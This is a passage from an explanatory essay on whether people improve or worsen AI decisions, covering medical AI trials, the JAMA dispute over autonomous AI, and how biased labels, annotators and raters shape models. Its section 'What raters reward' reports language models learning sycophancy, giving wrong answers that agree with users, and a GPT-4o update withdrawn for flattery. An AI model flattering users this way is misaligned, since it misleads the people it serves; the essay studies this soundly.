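This made customers better off because the advice was reasonably good. The AI alone and the bankers with the AI each got seven of the ten recommendations right. A bank that tested only the quality of its advice would miss this benefit.

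The size of the benefit in normal use is less certain. For each loan, customers saw the bankers' most common recommendation, which removes much of the variation between bankers. The descriptions of the advice also differed in more than the banker's involvement. For instance, customers who knew about the AI were told its accuracy, while those who thought the advice came only from a banker received no accuracy figure. If customers trust advice more because a person took part, they will also follow bad advice more closely.

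## Do doctors make medical AI better or worse?

In most recent trials with language models, doctors did better with AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in BMJ Digital Health & AI, contrasts such results with the "fundamental theorem of informatics", which it takes to mean that a person and a computer together outperform either alone (synergy). Charles Friedman, who proposed the theorem in 2009, claimed only that a person working with an information resource does better than the same person without it (augmentation), and the trials mostly support that claim.

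### A chatbot that outscored its users

In the best-known trial, run in late 2023 and reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use the internet and medical reference works, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored the whole answer.

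Doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which after adjustment was 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it (interval 2 to 30).

The 92% comes from only 18 answers, three for each case, which helps explain the wide interval. The score also depends on the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. The researchers refined theirs in advance, while the doctors wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 had used such a chatbot at most once before. The score for "AI alone" therefore partly reflects human skill at writing prompts, which the doctors may have lacked.

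The doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions when GPT-4 contradicted them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. It adds that the interval rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one.

### Four more experiments

Four other experiments have all three scores. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested doctors on what to do next for a patient. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025; trial published in npj Digital Medicine in March 2026) compared two ways of working with an AI on diagnosis. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used difficult kidney cases. McDuff and colleagues tested a Google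 model on published diagnostic puzzles, and *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists their results.

| Trial | AI | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| McDuff and colleagues, diagnosis | PaLM 2, adapted | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
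| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4, customised | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% or 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, kidney disease | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The scoring differed between trials, so the percentages can only be compared within a row. Doctors with AI never scored higher than the AI alone, but in the management trial and in Everett and colleagues' trial the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

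In the management trial, 92 doctors answered questions about decisions with no single right answer, such as whether to biopsy a spot on a patient's lung or keep watching it. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). Doctors using it scored 0.9 points below GPT-4 alone (interval 9.0 below to 7.2 above). The best estimate is that they did about as well as GPT-4 alone, but the results don't rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

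The marking may have favoured GPT-4 and the doctors who used it. Graders gave points for right answers and took none away for wrong ones, so covering more possibilities in a long answer could raise the score but not lower it. Language models tend to write long answers. The doctors using GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case.

Everett and colleagues tested whether a better-designed AI partner would help doctors more. They customised GPT-4 to assess each case independently, compare its assessment with the doctor's and describe where the two agreed and disagreed. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 27 doctors used the AI from the start of each case, while 43 answered first and then consulted it. Scores rose by 9.8 points (interval 4.6 to 15) when doctors used the AI from the start and by 6.8 points (interval 4.0 to 9.6) when they answered first.

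Overall scores for the two orders differed by 3.0 points (interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (interval 1.1 to 16). This is more evidence against the idea that reviewers should always answer before they see a machine's answer. Answering first did not help in the heart-sound trial either.

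In the doctor-first order, the AI's opinion was not fully independent. The customised model had instructions to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answer, but the researchers found signs in the transcripts that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway. Correlation neglect is therefore a risk here too.

The preprint gives the score for the AI alone as 90% in its abstract and 87% in its results. Neither figure was significantly different from the doctors' scores with AI. The 75% for doctors alone comes from the first answers of the 43 doctors who answered before consulting the AI, not from a separate group. Doctors who know they will get a second chance may put less effort into a first answer, which would make the AI's contribution look larger.

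### Good advice that doctors turned down

The kidney trial had 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists. Those in the AI group gave their diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these and left the other 93 wrong. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion.

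Most of the gap between 57.5% and 77.1% therefore came from doctors rejecting correct suggestions. They could list three diagnoses, so they could have added GPT-5's without giving up their own first choice. In the trials of deliberately wrong advice, doctors instead followed the AI too readily. Training that only warns doctors about AI's mistakes might reduce this overreliance but would probably make them reject more good advice.

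The AI group's first answers were right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the group that never saw AI suggestions, even though the researchers had assigned doctors to the groups at random. This could be chance, or the doctors may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. The safer baseline for the 57.5% is therefore the other group's 37.2%, which gives a gain of about 20 points. Doctors in the comparison group also had no other diagnostic resources, which may help explain why the gain was so much larger than in the first GPT-4 trial.

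### What doctors can add to a model

Doctors in the trials above failed to improve on the model, but Lam and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health that physicians' input improved language models' diagnoses of complex cases. Such an improvement is necessary for synergy but not sufficient.

In a 2025 study, Nikolas Zöller and colleagues used a formula to combine lists of possible diagnoses from doctors and five language models for more than 2,000 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. When the models missed a diagnosis, doctors often listed it. This suggests that doctors know things that could improve an AI's answers, but that much of this knowledge is lost when one doctor has to decide whether to accept the AI's advice.

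How much doctors can add depends on how often they make the same mistakes as the AI. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this in 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and a simulated patient. An AI built on GPT-4o followed every consultation, but in some the doctor couldn't see its suggestions. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who couldn't see it still gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for doctors who could see it, though the difference was not statistically significant.

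So doctors and the AI often made the same mistake independently, perhaps because the patient's symptoms pointed to the wrong disease. Overall, the AI raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the system.

OpenAI has tested whether physicians can improve a model's written answers. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, as a set of 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 scoring criteria that physicians wrote. OpenAI also asked physicians to write the best replies they could to these conversations. Those who worked without AI wrote replies that scored well below the models'. Others started from replies by OpenAI's models. On average, they improved on replies from the September 2024 models but not on those from the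 April 2025 models.

This fits the break-even calculation for a model that improves while its reviewers don't. The physicians still scored much higher when they started from the model's reply than when they wrote their own, so the AI was useful to them even when they added nothing to it.

The test probably puts the physicians at a disadvantage. Writing chatbot replies isn't part of their normal work, and they tended to write shorter ones, which would meet fewer criteria. They also knew only what the conversation told them about the person asking. And an average can hide important corrections. If a physician removes a dangerous dose from one reply and cuts useful details from three others, the average score could fall even though the replies have become safer.

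### Mammograms in Sweden

Some of the strongest evidence for AI in medicine comes from imaging. In *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) calls more accurate image interpretation AI's most significant contribution to medicine to date. In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025) pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians detected 79% of cancers with AI and 67% without it. Clinicians were also better at recognising scans without cancer when they used AI.

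In most of those studies, radiologists read old scans. In 2021, Kristina Lång and colleagues began a randomised trial called MASAI in Sweden's breast screening programme, with about 106,000 women. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in much of Europe. For the other half, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the software had marked as suspicious.

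AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. False alarms hardly rose, from 1.4% to 1.5% of women, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those the radiologists had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial does not prove that AI reduced these cancers, but it does rule out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

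This is good evidence for adding AI to a team of radiologists. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so we don't know what the software would have achieved alone. The software ranked women by risk and radiologists decided whom to call back, so to work alone it would need a cut-off score. A cut-off low enough to catch as many cancers might have sent many more healthy women for further tests, or it might have done better than the radiologists. We also can't tell how much of the benefit came from the marks on the images and how much from giving the riskiest mammograms more attention.

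MASAI made the right comparison for a country where a doctor must read every mammogram. A health service that wanted radiologists to stop reading low-risk mammograms would need a different trial, in which the software alone cleared some of the women.

### The dispute in JAMA

On 17 August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion essay by Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla. They claim that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who tries to correct its errors is likely to make its performance worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of medical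 work by 2030.

Three of the four have financial ties to the industry. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI and has a stake in Curai Health, which provides online primary care with AI. His son Neal is Curai's chief executive. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in healthcare, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. The fourth, Abe Baker-Butler, is a research fellow who works with Emanuel.

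The physician Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in JAMA are by people who profit from what they recommend. That is a reason to judge this essay on its evidence, like the others, though it does not justify the practice.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, also has an interest in the outcome. That same week, it released a framework that keeps doctors central to patient care. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), its chief executive, John Whyte, questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Most doctors seem to agree with him. In a Sermo survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority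 over AI recommendations. That preference isn't evidence that their authority improves care.

### Does oversight make good AI worse?

According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the essay's case against oversight rests largely on the 2024 meta-analysis and the 2025 review of clinical studies discussed earlier. The trials with language models support the same conclusion.

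However, doctors in most of these trials gave the answer themselves and used the AI as an adviser. Autonomous AI would act by default, and a doctor would step in occasionally. A doctor who stops one order in 200 can make at most 0.5% of the orders worse, whereas the doctors in the kidney trial rejected more than half of the correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trials may overstate the harm from light supervision, although a doctor who rarely steps in will also catch fewer errors. HealthBench came closer to testing supervision because physicians started from the model's answer. It found that, on average, they made the newer models' answers neither better nor worse.

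In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel gave the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. His arithmetic is sound, since a doctor who corrected half of the AI's mistakes would still do net harm if they changed more than about one in 2,000 of its right answers to wrong ones.

But no system in these trials came close to 99.9% accuracy. GPT-5 was right on 77.1% of the kidney cases. At that accuracy, a doctor who corrected 40% of its wrong answers would improve the results as long as he changed fewer than about 12% of its right answers to wrong ones. Whether oversight helps therefore depends on how accurate the system is at the task, and hospitals would have to measure both that accuracy and how often their doctors correct wrong answers or spoil right ones.

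### What simulated cases leave out

The claim that AI outperforms doctors comes mostly from simulated cases, and some of the comparisons put doctors at a disadvantage. In a study of Google's AMIE system, doctors interviewed actors by text chat, which they weren't used to. In a test on 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors, but the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. By contrast, Goh and colleagues let doctors use their normal resources in their trials.

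A written case also contains the work of a doctor who asked the patient questions, examined her, ordered tests and decided which findings to write down. An AI that reads the case isn't really working alone. Patients who consult a chatbot themselves may leave out an important symptom or describe it badly, which is one reason results with doctors may not apply to them.

Written cases also remove one of the main reasons a doctor might be right to overrule the AI, which is having facts the AI lacks. The doctor and the AI read the same text, whereas the bail judges who did better than an algorithm seemed to use facts it didn't have.

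In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant in an intensive care unit, describes acting on instinct, which a trial with written cases cannot measure. More than once, scans and scores indicated that a patient was stable, but she sensed that something was wrong and acted, which she believes changed the outcome. People remember the times their instinct was right better than the times it raised a false alarm, so we can't tell from her account how often instinct helps.

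A study by Brodeur and colleagues, listed in the Nature Medicine comment, used the records of 76 real emergency room patients. At triage, OpenAI's o1 model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. However, the study tested only written records, and nobody acted on the AI's diagnoses.

Better answers also don't necessarily lead to better health. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which an AI tool improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The trial tested clinicians with AI, so it does not show whether AI alone would have done better or worse. But its results suggest caution about studies that measure only the quality of written answers, including those that favour human oversight.

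Average scores also reveal little about rare, serious mistakes. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes NOHARM, a test of 31 language models on 100 real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's scores on other medical tests only moderately predicted its safety. Preventing such mistakes could justify keeping a doctor involved, but these trials have not shown that doctors are especially good at it.

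Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. Emanuel told Southwick that few studies take place in real clinics because there are no regulatory, liability or payment rules for autonomous AI yet. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes on medical AI, called the argument that AI may outperform doctors "unproven". That seems right for the care of real patients, but there is already fairly strong evidence that AI alone can do better than doctors using it at diagnosis from a complete written case.

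### Losing skill

Emanuel and his co-authors expect the gap between AI and doctors to grow, partly because doctors who rely on AI will lose their skills. They cite evidence from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now highlight possible growths on the screen.

In a 2025 study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI in colonoscopy, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one growth (an adenoma) in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

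The study was not randomised, so other changes could have contributed, such as a different mix of patients or a heavier workload. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may have come to expect the software to point out growths and searched less carefully when it was off. If so, a reminder might fix the problem, whereas lost skill would require practice. Researchers could distinguish inattention from lost skill by checking whether detection recovers soon after doctors stop using the software.

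The study measured doctors working without AI, so it does not directly show that they became worse at reviewing AI's output. If they did, review would stop being worthwhile at a lower level of AI accuracy. If the reviewer in the earlier break-even example corrected 30% of wrong answers instead of 40%, that level would fall from 88.9% to 85.7%.

Loss of skill can support either side of the dispute, because it makes doctors less useful as reviewers, which favours autonomous AI, but also makes it riskier to depend on AI. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will still need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes their computers down. If AI handled routine cases alone, doctors would get even less practice, and students might never learn the skills. A hospital that wants its doctors to be able to take over during an outage will have to give them regular work without AI, even on tasks where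 AI does better.

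## How does human bias enter the data an AI learns from?

Long before a doctor checks an AI's diagnoses, other people influence them by deciding what the model should predict and supplying the examples it learns from. The model often reproduces a systematic error that these people introduce, but it can also enlarge or even reverse it, depending on how the error gets in.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

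The best-documented case involves algorithms that US hospitals and insurers use to find the patients with complex illnesses who most need extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital.

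The algorithm's designers wanted to predict who would need care. Insurance records show what each patient cost but don't measure need, so the designers trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs, without using race. It predicted costs well, and by this measure it also looked fair. Among patients with a middling score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

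But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified people for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

The cause was lower spending on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, because everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments or taking time off work, discrimination by doctors, and lower trust in the health system.

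Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but the first will cost $8,000 next year and the second $6,200 because she sees specialists less often. Even an algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly gives her the lower score, so the nurse goes to the first patient.

To measure the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, changing only the label. The columns describe the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

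| Model trained to predict | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. It also selected patients who accounted for less of the hospital's spending, so a manager who cared only about saving money might prefer the model that predicted cost. But the algorithm's stated purpose was to help the sickest patients, and cost is a biased label for that purpose.

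The results also held outside this one hospital. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationally and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The true gap may have been larger than either count, because undiagnosed conditions don't appear in the records.

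Doctors could have corrected some of the bias. The hospital asked them to consider any patient who scored above the 55th percentile, and they could see further details from the patient's records. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. In simulations, picking patients at random from those with similar scores gave 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance, while picking those with the worst predicted health gave 26.9%. The simulations leave out practical obstacles to enrolment, but they suggest that the doctors removed very little of the bias the label introduced.

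Social media companies face a similar choice of label when they decide what their algorithms should promote. In Kellogg Insight's *Beware AI's Very Human Biases* (2026), social psychologist William Brady explains that an algorithm designed to maximise engagement promotes emotional and moralised posts, because people tend to engage with them. In his research, an alternative algorithm that reduced the influence of extreme users led to slightly lower engagement, but people said they enjoyed the platform more. A company that used engagement to measure enjoyment would therefore choose the algorithm that people enjoyed less.

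### Past decisions as labels

Software that screens job applicants often learns from recruiters' past decisions, so it copies their biases. If recruiters invited fewer women than equally qualified men to interviews, for example, the software learns to give women lower scores.

Removing applicants' gender from the data may not be enough, because other details can reveal it. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool trained on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. The tool had marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club.

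### When bias against a group makes a model favour it

A lender can avoid copying its officers' decisions by training a model on whether borrowers repaid. But it only has this information for applicants the officers approved, so the officers' bias still affects the data. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that under certain conditions the model reverses that bias instead of inheriting it.

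A hypothetical bank has many applicants whose files look the same. In meetings, officers learn something that isn't in the files, and it divides the applicants into three equal groups with 95%, 85% and 75% chances of repaying. The average is 85%, both for restaurant owners and for everyone else. Officers normally approve anyone with at least an 80% chance, but because they distrust restaurants, they require at least 90% from restaurant owners.

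They therefore approve two-thirds of the other applicants, 90% of whom repay, and one-third of the restaurant owners, 95% of whom repay. What a model learns from this depends on the label:

| Label | Other applicants | Restaurant owners |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, approved applicants only | 90% | 95% |
| Approved by an officer | 67% | 33% |
| Repaid, with every refusal counted as a failure to repay | 60% | 32% |

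In the first row, the model rates restaurant owners as the safer group because officers approved only the best of them. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In the other two rows, the model inherits the officers' bias.

In mathematical terms, officers approve a restaurant owner if

P(repays | file, meeting) ≥ c + τ

Here c is the standard for everyone else and τ measures the officers' bias. As τ rises, officers approve fewer restaurant owners, and those they still approve made the best impression. Among approved restaurant owners with the same file, the average repayment rate therefore rises or stays the same. The rate for other applicants does not change.

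The result holds only if officers know something useful that is not in the model's data. If they learned nothing from the meetings, they could not select the best restaurant owners on qualities missing from the files, and a stricter standard would not make the approved owners look better than their files suggest. The bank also has to record outcomes honestly. If its staff recorded late payments more strictly for restaurant owners than for other customers, the label would be biased. Finally, the model's data must show, directly or indirectly, who owns a restaurant. Otherwise the effect on the two groups could be in either direction.

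A model can favour a group and still be inaccurate about it. In the example, the true repayment rate is 85% for everyone, so the model overestimates the rate for both groups, and by more for restaurant owners. If a bank relied on the model and lent to every restaurant owner, it would see more defaults than it expected. Conversely, if officers had applied a lower standard to restaurant owners to help them, the model would have rated them as riskier.

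Rambachan and Roth illustrate the theory with records of New York police stops from 2008 to 2013. Officers who are biased against Black pedestrians search them on weaker suspicion, so more of those searches find nothing, and a model trained on the results will rate Black pedestrians as less likely to carry contraband. Rambachan and Roth created artificial datasets with different degrees of bias by choosing which real searches to keep. As the bias increased, a model that predicted contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while a model that predicted the search decisions placed more of them there. Because the selection rule met the theory's conditions, the exercise shows that reversal can happen in realistic data, but not how often it happens in practice.

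### Learning from inconsistent decisions

Inconsistent decisions can also give a model useful information. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, Cowgill (2019) uses a theoretical model to explain why training on biased past decisions can reduce bias, as he notes it has in several real settings.

For example, suppose a company's recruiters are prejudiced against applicants without a degree. If they are consistent, they interview none of them, and nobody finds out how those applicants would have done. If they are inconsistent, they might interview 50 out of 1,000 for no particular reason. If 20 of the 50 (40%) pass, compared with 30% of graduates, a model trained on the interview results will learn to recommend more people without degrees. The recruiters' inconsistency acts as a small experiment, so the model can make better decisions than the people who produced its data.

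This works only if the model learns from the results. A model trained on the recruiters' decisions would learn that people without degrees get an interview 5% of the time. The 50 must also be typical of the rest. If recruiters picked them because of an impressive phone call, the 40% would overstate how well the others would do. Cowgill concludes that experts' decisions may be poorer training data if the experts are too consistent.

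### Biased data and biased programmers

The programmers who build a model might also add bias. In a field experiment reported in *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine-learning engineers to write programs that predicted people's mathematics scores from details on a job application. About 80% of the engineers were taking a university training course, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

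In the study reported in *Biased Programmers?* (2020), researchers randomly gave some engineers representative training data and others a biased sample. An abstract of the paper describes the biased sample as made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at mathematics. If such a sample leaves out many women who are good at mathematics, a program trained on it will tend to underestimate women's mathematical ability. Some engineers with the biased sample received a reminder about algorithmic bias, and others received the reminder and a short guide to correcting for biased samples.

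Cowgill and colleagues report that the biased predictions came "mostly" from the biased data, but their summary of the experiment does not give percentages for the data and the programmers. They attribute a third of the benefit of better data to the programmers' behaviour, because those with better data spent more time on their programs and responded more to incentives. This third is a share of the improvement, not the programmers' share of the bias. If better data reduced bias by nine points, about three of those points would have come from the programmers' extra effort.

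The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people who scored low on a psychological test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. But programmers of the same gender tended to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of a man's and a woman's programs removed more error than averaging those of two men's programs. This suggests that mixed teams can help even if no member is less biased than the others.

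The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by reducing random error rather than bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most didn't understand it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

These results don't clear developers of responsibility for bias, because every engineer in the experiment had to predict the same thing from data that someone else had chosen. In the hospital case, the designers' choice of label caused the problem, and comparing programmers who were all given the same label could not have detected it. The relative effects of data and programmers also depend on how flawed the researchers made the data, so they could differ in another experiment.

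### Annotators' judgments

Some tasks have no past decisions or outcomes to learn from, so companies pay people called annotators to label examples. If a model has to recognise abusive comments, for instance, annotators read thousands of comments and mark the ones they consider abusive. The model then learns what those annotators regard as abuse.

Annotators' beliefs affect the labels they give. In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues reported that annotators who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, and more likely to rate posts written in African American English as toxic. Annotators may also lack information. In a 2019 study, Sap and colleagues found that people were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew it was in African American English. They also found that models trained on existing collections of labelled tweets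 were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American.

A majority vote can hide such differences. Suppose 70 out of 100 annotators consider a phrase harmless and 30 consider it abusive. The majority label is "harmless", and the disagreement is left out of the training data. If the 30 are mostly members of the group that the phrase insults, the model learns the opinion of people whom the phrase doesn't affect.

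In Kellogg Insight, the psychologist Tessa Charlesworth argues that annotators who are all White men in Silicon Valley might overlook biases that others would notice. This is her expert opinion, not a measured result. The programming experiment suggests that more varied annotators could help because they make different mistakes, though programming differs from labelling comments.

### What raters reward

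Language models first learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it in English, that contains the biases of the people who wrote it. Charlesworth doubts that companies will start again with better text and expects larger gains from changing the later stages of training. At one of those stages, people rate the model's answers.

A rater typically sees two answers to the same request and chooses the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

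1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

After raters score a language model's answers, the company adjusts the model so that its answers get higher scores. If raters reward something besides correctness, the model learns to provide that too.

Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one that agrees with the user, and they choose the wrong one 60% of the time. The reward model will score the wrong answer about 0.4 higher. A language model that always gave the highest-scoring answer would then choose the wrong one every time. Companies usually limit how far training on these scores can change a model, which reduces the effect but doesn't necessarily remove it.

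Evidence suggests that people reward agreement and style when they rate AI answers. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed a collection of these ratings and found that whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In 2024 the organisers of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers, found that longer answers tended to win more votes.

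More recent evidence comes mainly from ordinary users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this may have weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. It had also made several other changes at the same time, so the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed.

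*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues on sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear. The study found that these answers made people trust and prefer a model more. They also made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict with someone else, so people preferred answers that may have been worse for them. In her own research, Charlesworth found that people were more likely to choose an AI that reflects the world as it is, including its biases, than one that might challenge their biases.

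Paid raters may be less swayed by flattery than these users, because they have instructions and usually judge answers to other people's questions. A company that trains its models on users' own ratings lacks these safeguards.

### From people to a model and back to people

A model can exaggerate a small bias in its labels and then pass it on to people who didn't have it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average, showing each group for half a second. Half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

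Glickman and Sharot trained the same type of model on other labels to find out why. The lean is the number of percentage points by which "more sad" exceeded its true share:

| Labels | Lean in the labels | Lean in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, except for 3% switched | 3 | 3 |
| People's answers | 3 | 15 |
| Random, with slightly more "sad" | 3 | 50 |

The model exaggerated the bias when the labels were also full of random errors. If labels are random, nothing in the faces helps to predict them, so the best strategy is always to give the more common answer. The model in the last row did this and called every group sad. People's answers were right only 63% of the time, so the model trained on them also exaggerated the bias, but by less. Random errors in labels can therefore make a systematic error worse, even though the random errors would cancel out if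 many labels were averaged.

People mostly corrected their own bias during the task. They answered "more sad" 57% of the time in the first quarter and 52% after that. The model learned from all the answers, including the more biased early ones.

Fifty new people then did the task. After some practice they showed no bias, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Next, they gave an answer for each group of faces, saw the model's answer and could change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the model's, became more biased over time, averaging 56% "more sad" overall and 61% in the last part of the session. The experience had changed how they judged new faces, not just whether they accepted the model's answer in a particular case.

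This did not happen when people saw other people's answers in the same way. One reason is that the model's answers were more biased. Another is that people trusted the model more, changing their answers in 33% of disagreements with it but only 11% of those with a person. When Glickman and Sharot told people that the model's answers came from a person, the share of "more sad" answers reached only 55% by the end.

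In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points made their own estimates more biased, while an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms influenced people about equally, although people believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

The effect also appeared with a real product. When Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men, far above their share of the profession. After seeing these pictures, people chose a White man more often when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, while a comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

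Glickman and Sharot warn of a snowball effect, in which small errors grow as people and AI learn from each other. Their faces experiment covers one round of that cycle, from people to a model and then to new people. They did not train a second model on the new people's answers, so the experiment does not show whether the bias would keep growing. The task also encouraged amplification, since people had half a second to judge 12 faces and made many random errors. With labels as accurate as those in the table's second row, the model passed on a three-point bias without enlarging it.

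## How does the person asking change the answer?

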